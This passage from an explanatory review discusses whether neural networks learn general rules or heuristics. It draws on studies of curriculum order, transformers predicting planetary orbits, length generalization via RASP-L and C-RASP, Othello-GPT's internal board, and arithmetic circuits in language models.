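| Networks, rule only | 19.4% | 39.7% | 58.3% |

The same examples in a different order thus led to different strategies in both people and networks. Part of this effect is recency, because the group with decreasing exceptions ended on a block that had none. When Rubruck and colleagues gave every network the same extra block of mixed trials at the end, the harm from decreasing exceptions disappeared, while the benefit of increasing them only shrank, from 6.3 to 4.0 percentage points of accuracy on the exceptions.

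The close match between people and networks is less impressive than the table suggests, because the researchers chose the networks' learning rate, internal noise and rate of random errors to reproduce human accuracy. The benefit itself doesn't depend on that choice, as it appeared in 34 of the 35 combinations of learning rate and noise they tried. A more serious limit is that all eight bugs appeared in training, so the final test can't show whether a learner used a rule with two exceptions or memorized all eight answers. The evidence that learners began with the rule comes from early in training, when both people and networks got the exceptions wrong more often than chance, as they would if they were applying the rule to every bug.

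Rubruck and colleagues think that learning a simple rule makes a network stop representing the features that the rule ignores, and that a gradual increase in exceptions helps the network represent them again. To test this, they first trained new networks on a different set of bugs, teaching some a rule about one feature and others a rule that required two. Gradually increasing the exceptions in the original task then improved accuracy on those exceptions by 5.1 points in the first group and 1.8 in the second. When they froze the hidden layer, so that earlier training couldn't change which features it represented, the two groups benefited equally.

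The order of examples can matter even when nobody designs it. *Memorize or generalize?* (2018) trained many copies of a recurrent network to find one that combined familiar operations correctly. Whether a copy succeeded depended on seemingly minor chance factors, including the order in which it saw the tasks, but not on its starting weights.

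## Which architectures and input encodings bring the rule within reach?

Even with suitable data, a network's design can prevent it from learning the rule or make another solution easier to find. Planetary orbits are a useful test because two rules describe the same motion. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, and Newton later derived those ellipses from his law of gravity. A network could predict a planet's path using either rule or some other method.

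### A test of how a network extrapolates

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called the inductive bias probe. A small dataset does not determine the answers to new questions, so what a network learns from the dataset depends on the network's inductive bias. If the network represents the true state of a system, this bias should lead it to treat inputs that correspond to the same state alike.

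One of their examples is an agent that moves along a row of five positions, starting at the first. The input is a list of moves, and the true state is the agent's current position. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" are different inputs, but both leave the agent at position 2. Once a network has learned to predict the next move, the probe works as follows:

1. Give each true state a random label, 0 or 1.
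2. Train the network further on 100 inputs with these labels.
3. Record its predictions for new inputs.
4. Repeat with 100 different labelings, starting from the original network each time.

Two scores summarize the predictions. R-IB measures whether the network respects states, and D-IB whether it distinguishes them:

$$\text{R-IB} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(\hat m_D(X_i), \hat m_D(X_j)) \,\big|\, \phi(X_i) = \phi(X_j)\big]$$

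$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(\hat m_D(X_i), \hat m_D(X_j)) \,\big|\, \phi(X_i) \neq \phi(X_j)\big]$$

Here $D$ is one of the small datasets, $\hat m_D$ is the network after training on it, and $\phi(X)$ is the true state behind input $X$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 if they don't, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over datasets and pairs of inputs. Both scores are necessary, because a network that always outputs 0 gets a perfect R-IB and the worst possible D-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

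All five architectures they trained on the row of positions learned to predict only legal moves. But the transformer scored just 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB. An LSTM, a recurrent network that updates an internal memory after each input, scored 0.78 and 0.92. (On the board game Othello, all five had a weak bias toward the true board.)

### Accurate orbits, nonsensical forces

For the orbits, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions on new solar systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from just repeating the planet's last position.

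The state of an orbit consists of continuous quantities such as positions, velocities and masses, so two inputs almost never share a state exactly. The probe therefore measures how close two predictions are, instead of whether they agree:

$$\hat I(x_i, x_j) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\hat m_D(x_i) - \hat m_D(x_j))^2\big]$$

Vafa and colleagues computed the same quantity for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. A network with a bias toward Newtonian mechanics should match the oracle, but their network did not. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

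They also trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, using examples from thousands of solar systems. Newton's law gives the force as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them, and $G$ is a constant. A search program then looked for a formula that would reproduce the network's predicted forces from the masses and the distance. For one sample of solar systems it returned $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't involve the distance at all. For another it returned $F \propto \sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$. Five samples gave five different formulas. When the researchers applied the same search to the predictions of a simple method that had the true state, it found Newton's law all five times.

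Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. This goes further than the evidence, because a single retrained network made the predictions for all five samples. If those predictions follow no simple formula, searching for one in different samples may well return a different formula each time. So although the experiment is good evidence that the network had not found Newton's law, it is only weak evidence that the network contained several other laws.

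The test could be called unfair. A planet's path around a much heavier star hardly depends on the planet's mass, so the network can't infer that mass, which is part of the formula, from the planet's positions. The researchers partly allowed for this by including two true forces from each test orbit in the extra training data, which leaves only the distance to account for. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and it did no better.

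### Seven thousand unrelated symbols

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to design choices, starting with how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, as if it were a word. Each symbol starts with a random list of 768 numbers, its embedding. Neighboring bins therefore start out as unrelated as distant ones, and the network has to learn from examples which bins are close together.

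Liu and colleagues tested how well it had learned this by looking for a direction in the embeddings that would recover each bin's true coordinate. The best direction gave an $R^2$ of about 0.86. The bins covered 100 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from Earth to the Sun), so if every bin counts equally, this still leaves a typical error of about 11 units, more than Saturn's distance from the Sun. In these embeddings, a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds, one for each quadrant.

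They then studied when a good map develops, using one-dimensional sine waves instead of orbits. The error of the map closely followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

where $D$ is the amount of training data and $V$ is the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins makes the error about 2.5 times as large, while doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. Finer bins therefore need more than proportionally more data. Lengthening the embeddings beyond about eight numbers hardly helped. When Liu and colleagues used 7,000 bins and up to 100 million training symbols, progress slowed markedly, and cutting the number of bins to 128 improved the map dramatically.

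A force that depends on distance is hard to compute without a good map, so this is a plausible but unproven cause of the failure. The original network could hardly have predicted positions so accurately without distinguishing nearby bins somewhere in its layers, perhaps in a form that no single direction in the embeddings captures. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map could be non-linear.

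### Continuous coordinates and noisy contexts

The simplest way to supply the map is to give the network the coordinates as numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues explain that a network generating an orbit uses each predicted position as input for the next prediction, so small errors build up. Bins limit these errors by forcing every prediction back onto a fixed set of positions. Without this correction, the predicted planet often fell into the Sun or flew off to infinity.

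Their remedy was to add random noise to the past positions during training, while still asking for the true next position:

$$L = \sum_i \big\lVert r_{i+1} - f_\theta(r_i + \sigma\epsilon_i, \dots, r_0 + \sigma\epsilon_0)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $r_i$ is the planet's position at step $i$, $\epsilon_i$ is random noise and $\sigma$ sets its strength. The network learns to make good predictions from slightly wrong inputs. They tested this on simpler orbits, each with one planet, by giving the network 50 positions and letting it generate the next 50. A moderate amount of noise worked best. With the best noise level, continuous coordinates beat the best choice of bins at every amount of training data. Without noise, continuous coordinates could do worse than bins when there was a lot of data, as in the original experiment.

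### Ellipses or forces

These changes improved the network's predictions but didn't make it represent forces precisely. Whether it did depended on its context length, the number of past positions it could use.

Newton's law needs only two positions. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} - (\Delta t)^2\, GM\,\frac{r_t}{\lVert r_t\rVert^3}$$

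where $M$ is the Sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull toward the Sun. Suppose a planet is on a circular orbit of radius 1, with $GM = 1$ and a time step of 0.2, as in Liu and colleagues' data. If it is now at (1, 0) and was last at (0.980, −0.199), a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The pull moves it back by 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

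Kepler's rule uses a longer history. Every point on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus satisfies

$$\lVert r\rVert = p - e_x x - e_y y$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the point's coordinates and $p$, $e_x$ and $e_y$ are fixed for each orbit. Three exact positions therefore determine the shape, and further positions help to average out noise.

Liu and colleagues used linear probes to see which of these quantities they could read from the internal states. They report the following approximate $R^2$ values, using the best layer for the forces:

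| Context length | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

One architecture, trained on the same kind of data, represented Newton's quantities more precisely with a short context and Kepler's with a long one. The long context also gave more accurate predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating the next step from two points. A researcher who chose the context length by prediction error would have chosen the long context, and so the model that fits ellipses. Liu and colleagues chose a context of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's equation.

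Liu and colleagues undervalue the ellipse-fitting network when they describe it as a mere curve-fitter that effectively memorizes its training distribution. Every orbit in their data is an ellipse, so Kepler's rule holds throughout the data and is as genuine a rule there as Newton's. Newton's law covers a wider domain, including three bodies that pull on one another. They speculate that a network with Newton's law would handle unfamiliar situations better, but their experiments don't test this.

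Their results also don't fully answer Vafa and colleagues' negative finding. The probes don't establish that the network uses the forces. Because $GM$ was 1 in every orbit, the force depended only on the planet's position, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass, which the earlier test required.

### Who supplied the rule?

The designer plays a much larger part in Freeborn's example of planetary motion. Freeborn imagines a mechanical neural network at the court of Emperor Rudolf II, and trains two modern versions of it on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. The data include 12 oppositions, dates when Mars and the Sun are on opposite sides of the sky.

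The baseline version takes a date and returns two angles that give Mars's place in the sky. It fits one curve to the observed longitudes and another to the latitudes. The Keplerian version assumes that Mars travels around the Sun on an ellipse and sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Training adjusts the ellipse, and fixed geometry converts the resulting positions into angles as seen from Earth. The fitted orbit has an eccentricity (a measure of how far an ellipse is from a circle) of 0.096 and a period of 687.05 days. The modern values are about 0.093 and 687 days.

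Freeborn credits the baseline with capturing several real regularities, including the repeating cycle of Mars's position relative to the Sun, but it can't have captured this cycle as a general rule. Each of its curves consists of finitely many straight pieces, so the last piece continues in a straight line forever, while Mars keeps repeating its loops. With the raw date as input, a network of this kind can imitate a periodic motion only over a limited stretch of time, no matter how much it is trained.

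The Keplerian version can continue the motion indefinitely because its designer restricted it to ellipses. Freeborn acknowledges that this weakens the result, but replies that Kepler also searched only a restricted set of curves. The comparison is limited because Kepler changed the set he was searching when combinations of circles failed, whereas the network could not have rejected ellipses.

One way to separate what a network learned from what its design supplied is to ask what the same design would have done under a different law. Suppose gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. Orbits would generally no longer be ellipses, and Freeborn's Keplerian version could not represent them. The elliptical form therefore came from the design. Training did find that the orbit isn't a circle, since the design allowed an eccentricity of zero, but any standard curve-fitting program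 given the same formula could have estimated the same few numbers.

Other designs leave the network more to learn from training. In a 2023 study cited by Vafa and colleagues, Lemos and colleagues built Newton's laws of motion into a network, trained it on orbital data and recovered his law of gravitation. Those laws of motion would also hold under an inverse-cube force, so the inverse-square form came from training. Liu and colleagues built in even less, since a context of two positions and smooth coordinates would suit many force laws.

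### Built-in symmetries

A designer can also build in a property of the rule without supplying the rule. Freeborn's torus network, for instance, received each point as three coordinates and couldn't match the torus's symmetry exactly. If it had received each point's distance from the axis and its height instead, rotating the point about the axis would not have changed the network's output, whatever the weights.

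The general term for this is equivariance. A network $f$ is equivariant if

$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

for every input $x$ and every transformation $g$ in some chosen set, such as all rotations. If someone rotates a scene of colliding blocks, the predicted positions rotate with it. Such a network passes Freeborn's robustness test for rotations even before training, so passing that test is no evidence that it has learned anything. It could also still use a patchwork to predict the collisions, as long as the patchwork works the same way in every direction.

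A Hamiltonian network builds in conservation of energy. For a position $q$ and momentum $p$, it outputs a single number $H(q, p)$, from which fixed equations derive the motion:

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}$$

As the system moves, $H$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\frac{\partial H}{\partial p} - \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\frac{\partial H}{\partial q} = 0$$

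So $H$ stays constant whatever the weights are, apart from small errors from computing the motion in steps. Training still has to make $H$ match the real energy. This basic design is wrong for a system that loses energy to friction.

### Do built-in symmetries still help at scale?

Many researchers expect built-in structure to matter less as data and computing power grow, since a large network could learn symmetries from examples. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tested this on simulated collisions between rigid objects. It compared a standard transformer with one equivariant to rotations, translations and reflections, over a thousandfold range of computing budgets.

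The equivariant transformer had a lower error than the standard transformer at every compute budget, by a similar factor each time. It also needed less data, but the standard transformer could largely close that gap with data augmentation, training on randomly rotated and shifted copies of the examples. So a model can learn this symmetry from examples, but doing so takes more computing.

The comparison depends on how one measures computation. Brehmer and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations each network needs in theory. They note that two networks with the same count could differ tenfold in actual training time, and that their equivariant software was less efficient. Both networks also had other structure built in, including the fact that each object keeps its shape.

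*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) reports a stronger result. In networks that predict the forces between atoms, the advantage of built-in symmetry grew with scale. If error falls as a power of compute, a growing advantage means that networks with and without built-in symmetry have different exponents, whereas a constant advantage would mean that the exponents are the same. A difference of 0.1 would double the advantage with each thousandfold increase in compute.

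Neither study supports the idea that building symmetry into a network becomes useless at scale, at least for physical problems where the symmetry is exact. But designers don't always find it worthwhile. Brehmer and colleagues mention prominent models of protein folding and molecular shapes whose developers chose ordinary networks with data augmentation.

### Rules for sequences of any length

Some rules apply to inputs of any length, such as "is the number of 1s in this list odd?", a task known as parity. A simple machine can follow this rule by remembering whether the count so far is odd or even and updating that after each input:

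$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

Here $q_t$ is the machine's state after input $\sigma_t$, and $\delta$ is the fixed rule for updating it. A machine with finitely many states is a finite automaton. A recurrent network can also update its state one input at a time. A transformer processes all the inputs together in a fixed number of layers, so it can't take one step per input if the sequence of inputs is long.

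*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) showed that a transformer often doesn't need a separate layer for each input to track an automaton's state. Each input changes the state in a fixed way, and two changes in a row amount to a single combined change. A transformer can therefore combine neighboring changes in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. For 100 inputs, this takes only seven rounds. For many automata, a constant number of layers is enough, whatever the length of the input. Parity needs just one layer, which adds up the 1s and then determines whether the total is odd.

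They call these solutions "shortcuts" because they take fewer sequential steps. In principle, a shortcut can be exactly right for every input of a given length, unlike the position rule for stars and moons. In experiments with 19 automata and sequences of 100 inputs, the best of 20 transformer training runs reached over 99 percent accuracy on new sequences for every automaton, though training was unstable. The networks saw at most a million sequences, far too few of the possible ones for a lookup table to work.

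The solutions became less accurate when Liu, Ash and colleagues changed the proportion of ones in the input, and much less accurate on longer lists, while an LSTM remained perfect. A random list of 100 zeros and ones rarely contains more than 65 ones, so a network that solves parity by counting gets little practice in deciding whether 80 is odd or even. The automaton doesn't need the count. Counting could have been a general solution, but it became a shortcut in the usual sense because the network had learned to interpret only the counts that were common in training.

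Two changes together kept the transformer accurate on longer lists. It output each intermediate state before moving on, a method known as a scratchpad, and the researchers biased its attention toward recent inputs. It then worked through the list step by step, as a recurrent network does.

### Programs that suit a transformer

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley et al., 2023) proposes a way to predict which rules a transformer will extend to longer inputs. The method uses RASP-L, a restricted version of the programming language RASP, in which each line corresponds to something a transformer layer can do. RASP-L has no loops and allows only simple operations on positions, such as moving to the next one or checking which of two comes first. It forbids operations like finding the middle of the input, because a transformer may need different weights to do that at each length.

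They conjecture that a transformer will probably extend a task to longer inputs under three conditions. A single transformer must be able to do the task at every length, a short RASP-L program must exist for it, and the training data must rule out every shorter program that fails on longer inputs. Zhou and colleagues tested this on several tasks:

| Task | Short RASP-L program? | Result on longer inputs |
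|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Nearly perfect at twice the training length |
| Copy a list without repeats | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
| Copy a list of two repeating symbols | None found | Failed |
| Add two numbers | None found | No better than chance |
| Parity | None found | No better than chance |
| Add, with digits reversed and labeled | Yes | Most runs perfect at 50 digits after training beyond 40 |
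| Parity, with a scratchpad | Yes | Most runs began to succeed at length 50 after training beyond 35 |

Reversing and labelling the digits in an addition problem makes it easier for a transformer without changing the arithmetic. In 381 + 619, the first digit of the answer depends on a carry that starts in the last column and passes through all the others. A transformer that writes the answer from left to right has to work out every carry before it writes the first digit. If the digits are reversed, each carry depends only on the current column and the digit just written. Putting a letter before each digit as a label lets the network find the digits that belong to the same column without calculating their positions.

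A scratchpad can also lower accuracy. It did so when Zhou and colleagues had a transformer find the most frequent symbol in a list, because the intermediate steps needed a longer RASP-L program than the task itself. More varied training data could partly make up for an awkward format. Transformers learned to add long numbers written in the normal digit order, with labels, once the data contained enough long chains of carries.

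The conjecture is a version of the description length principle that measures program length in a language suited to the network. The choice of language matters more here than it did for "plus" and "quus", because translation adds at most a fixed length to a program only if each language can express the other's programs. Parity takes only a few characters in Python, but Zhou and colleagues found no natural way to write it in RASP-L without a scratchpad.

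### When counting is enough

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves part of this conjecture. It uses C-RASP, a related language whose programs count how many earlier positions have some property, add or subtract the counts, and compare them. Such a program can check whether a list has more a's than b's, or whether its brackets balance. It can also count the 1s in a list, but it has no operation that tests whether the count is odd.

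The theorem concerns an idealized learner that fits all inputs up to length $n/2$ while keeping a measure of the transformer's complexity low. If a C-RASP program exists for the task, then for large enough $n$ the learner is correct up to length $n$. The complexity limit leaves only finitely many candidate algorithms, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some length. Once the training inputs are long enough to include a mistake by every wrong algorithm, the learner can only choose a correct one.

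Huang and colleagues also proved that this guarantee does not cover some tasks. In the transformers they analyze, the first half of an input of length $N$ can pass only about $\log N$ bits to the second half. Copying an arbitrary list needs about $N$ bits, so no single transformer of this kind can copy lists of every length.

They then trained real transformers on strings of length up to 50 from 17 sets and tested them on lengths up to 150. They had found C-RASP programs for 13 of the sets and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers succeeded on the 13 sets that have programs and failed on the other four.

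Positional information can determine whether a model can express the rule. A C-RASP program can tell whether a string of a's has even length if it can use a marker that alternates between odd and even positions, but not otherwise. The marker doesn't help with parity in strings of mixed 0s and 1s, where the number of 1s has no fixed relation to position.

The theorem doesn't specify how long the training inputs must be, and the learner it assumes is not gradient descent. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) gives a sufficient training length for one class of C-RASP programs. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension called C\*-RASP, which gives a similar guarantee without assuming a fixed set of symbols.

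*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) identifies exactly which finite automata C-RASP covers. One example compares strings made of the blocks "ab" and "bbaa", in any order, with strings made the same way from "ab" and "aabb". Transformers' accuracy on longer strings differed sharply between the two kinds, although they look almost equally complicated.

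The difference is whether counting is enough. In strings built from the blocks "ab" and "aabb", the beginnings "a" and "aab" both contain one more a than b. Another a may follow "a" but not "aab", and counts of this kind can't separate the two in strings of every length, so a network has to store which letter came last. With the blocks "ab" and "bbaa", the beginnings "b" and "bba" both contain one more b than a. Here the network can count how often the lead of b's has risen from zero to one and how often from one to two. The two counts are equal after "bba" and unequal after "b", however many complete blocks came before.

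Yang and colleagues trained transformers on 125 sets of strings with lengths up to 50 and tested them on lengths up to 500. They removed all position information and put a separator between letters to stop the networks from reading off the latest letter. The transformers remained nearly perfect on the sets that C-RASP covers, but their accuracy on the others soon collapsed. The main results show the best successful run for each set, with settings chosen by accuracy on the longest strings, so they are evidence of what a transformer can learn under favorable conditions, not of what a typical run will do.

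### Expressible and cheap

The orbit and sequence experiments suggest that a network can find a rule that works beyond its training data only if some setting of its parameters computes the rule across the whole domain. They also suggest that this setting must be simple for the architecture to implement compared with other solutions that fit the training data.

A rule can fail either part of this condition. Freeborn's baseline can't express a motion that repeats forever, and the transformers that Huang and colleagues analyze can't express parity at every length. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues' network could probably express Newton's law at both context lengths, since a network that receives 100 positions can ignore 98 of them. But with a long context, it could also fit an ellipse, which coped better with noise.

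Changing the architecture can make a rule easier to learn. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly, more times for harder inputs. This provides the loop that RASP-L lacks. On tasks such as parity, copying and addition, the looped networks generalized to longer inputs better than the alternatives they were compared with.

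The condition doesn't guarantee success. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) suggests that a small transformer might find a short RASP program by chance, but that a large one with random starting weights would mix many computations together chaotically. Training may then have no useful signal until one of those computations begins to improve the model's predictions. Zhou and colleagues are similarly cautious, using RASP-L to predict which tasks a transformer will extend to longer inputs without claiming that the trained weights resemble the program.

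## Have language models and game models learned rules or heuristics?

Researchers have looked inside trained transformers for the rules of the board game Othello and of arithmetic. In both cases, some found an orderly internal structure and others found a collection of heuristics.

### A game without a board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if the new disc and another disc of the same color enclose a straight line of the opponent's discs, which then change color. To tell which moves are legal, a player needs to know the current color of the discs, and a disc can change color many times in a game.

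In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. Each move was one of 60 symbols, one for every square except the four occupied at the start. The network received neither the board nor the rules, and nothing in its input indicated that C4 is next to C5. The researchers trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games.

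On new games, the first version's top choice was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 5.17 percent for the championship version and 93.29 percent for an untrained network. To test whether the network had memorized games, the researchers trained another one without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still 0.02 percent, so it can't have been repeating move sequences from its training.

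### Reading the board and changing it

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the color of each square from the network's internal state. Linear probes were wrong for at least 20 percent of squares, while a slightly more flexible probe, with one hidden layer, was wrong for only 1.7 percent when reading the seventh layer. The probe's flexibility can't explain its success, because the same kind of probe was wrong for over 25 percent of squares in an untrained network. This check matters because a flexible enough map can find almost any algorithm in almost any network.

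To find out whether the network uses this information, they altered it:

1. Give the network part of a game and read the board from its internal state with the probe.
2. Choose one square, and adjust the internal state until the probe reports a different content for it, such as a black disc instead of a white one.
3. Run the next layer and repeat the adjustment there, because later layers partly undo it.
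4. Compare the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board.

The adjustment in step 2 repeats a small change to the internal state $x$:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the board the probe reads, $B'$ is the altered board, $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch between them, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The list of moves stays the same.

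For an altered board with ten legal moves, the researchers took the network's ten highest-ranked moves and counted the illegal ones among them plus the legal ones missing from them. Errors averaged 2.68 per position without the adjustment and 0.12 with it. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the adjustment reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. Those positions can't have appeared in training, so this is strong evidence that the network computes its moves from an internal board. Freeborn's derivation condition requires this kind of evidence.

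### Mine and theirs

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had failed because the network encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white.

Let $c$ be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let $t$ be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The network encodes $m = ct$, which is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs". Recovering the color requires the product $c = mt$, which a linear probe can't compute from $m$ and $t$, but the probe can still tell occupied squares from empty ones. About 47 percent of squares were occupied, so a probe that detected every disc but guessed its color at random would be wrong for about 23.5 percent of squares. The linear probes of Li and colleagues were wrong for 20 to 23 percent.

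Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg instead trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "theirs" or "empty". The probes were almost perfect, and the researchers could change the network's moves by changing its internal state along the directions the probes had found. Li and colleagues had described the representation as essentially nonlinear because they had probed for the wrong variable.

The result holds across several networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They found that all seven learned the layout of the board and used very similar features to represent it.

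### One board, many local rules

An accurate internal board doesn't show how the network computes it. A programmer would write one short procedure that checks outward from the new disc in each of eight directions, and use it for every square. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, which describes an attempt to reverse-engineer Othello-GPT, reports that the network instead uses many independent decision rules, each concerning a small part of the board.

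One hidden unit, for example, activates when the opponent has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It then pushes B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs". The unit does nothing for the same pattern in another row. It is also only a heuristic, because the move to A4 might have captured discs along a diagonal and left row 4 unchanged. Other units then have to correct it. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it has only the heuristics.

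Local rules could make only one mistake in 10,000 moves because an Othello board is small. A capture needs a new disc at one end of a line and an existing disc at the other, with at least one square between them. There are only 960 such pairs of squares. A standard transformer of this size has 16,384 hidden units in its eight layers, so it could devote several to each pair. A set of rules covering every pair would be right on every possible board, even though each rule would apply to only one pair.

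The architecture also does little to favor a more general solution. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in the list of moves, but the squares of the board aren't positions in that list. To reuse one capture rule everywhere, the network would have to learn which squares are neighbors and then apply that knowledge through a general mechanism. A reader commenting on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argues that this may be less efficient than repeating the full conditions for each square, and that the network may already be close to the best solution its design allows.

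So the two findings are compatible. The network uses many local rules to update a single board representation, and it uses that representation to choose moves. This would also explain why later layers partly undid the researchers' changes, since those layers still apply their own rules to the list of moves, which the researchers had not changed.

The network is partly unified and partly fragmented by Votsis's standard. Having the right color for D4 supports its predictions for every move that depends on D4, but handling captures from A4 correctly is no evidence that it handles captures from A5 correctly.

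### What the network falls back on

In the inductive bias probe of Vafa and colleagues, a network that relied on the true board would score high on both R-IB (treating identical boards alike) and D-IB (telling different boards apart). They ran the probe on networks that had learned to predict Othello moves and on untrained networks of the same design:

| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained on Othello | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained on Othello |
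|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Simple recurrent network | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |

Learning Othello made the transformer more likely to treat different boards alike and no more consistent about identical ones. Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal moves. In all the architectures they tested, predictions for two different boards were more similar when the boards allowed the same moves. When they trained networks further to write out the whole board, the boards the networks produced often contained mistakes but still had exactly the right set of legal moves.

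This fits the training task, which rewards a network for distinguishing two boards only if their legal moves differ. It also conflicts less with the probe results than it seems to, because an error rate of 1.7 percent per square averages about one wrong square per 64-square board. A network can therefore do very well on Li and colleagues' measure and still rarely produce a perfect board.

The tests also measure different things. Li and colleagues showed that a trained network represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves. Vafa and colleagues changed the weights by further training and measured what the network relied on for a new task. A network can represent the board without relying on it for everything it learns later. On Freeborn's definition, which ties understanding to one property at a time, there is a strong case that Othello-GPT understands which moves are legal,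 but a weaker case that it understands the board as a whole.

### Arithmetic by voting

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that language models do arithmetic using a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorized answers.

The first step was to find the hidden units that matter. Researchers run the model on one question, replace a unit's activity with its activity on a different question, and measure how the probabilities change:

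$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{q_2}{p_2} + \frac{p_1}{q_1}\right) - 1$$

Here $p_1$ and $q_1$ are the probabilities of the original question's answer before and after replacing the unit's activity, and $p_2$ and $q_2$ are the corresponding probabilities for the other question's answer. The score is zero if the replacement changes nothing and high if it shifts probability from the original answer to the other one.

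The second step was to work out what each unit contributes. A hidden layer's output is a sum over its units:

$$y = \sum_i H_i V_i$$

$H_i$ measures how active unit $i$ is, and $V_i$ is a fixed list of numbers that raises the scores of some answers and lowers those of others. Some units were active when one of the numbers, or the result, fell in a certain range. Others responded to a remainder, to a pattern of digits or to two equal numbers, and some promoted a small set of answers to division questions. One unit in layer 30 most strongly promoted the answers "5", "005" and "05", followed by "948" and "891", which have no obvious connection to 5.

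Suppose a model has to add 47 and 38. One unit might promote answers from 80 to 89, and another might promote answers that end in 5. Neither unit alone determines the sum, but 85 is the only answer that both promote.

The researchers also found that these heuristics were already the main source of the model's accuracy early in training. By contrast, the small networks trained on modular addition first relied on memorization, which a general algorithm later replaced.

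### A helix and two pathways

Other researchers have described addition in language models in more orderly terms. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent a number $a$ approximately by the values

$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

The first value grows steadily while the others go around in circles, so the numbers lie along a kind of helix. The circle with $T = 10$ returns to its starting point every ten numbers and so encodes the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the models combine the helix positions of $a$ and $b$ into the position of $a+b$, much as the modular-addition network combines angles. Intervening on the helix affected the models' answers.

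Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found two pathways running in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the sum. The other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. The estimate can be rough, because the last digit determines the answer as long as the estimate is off by less than 5.

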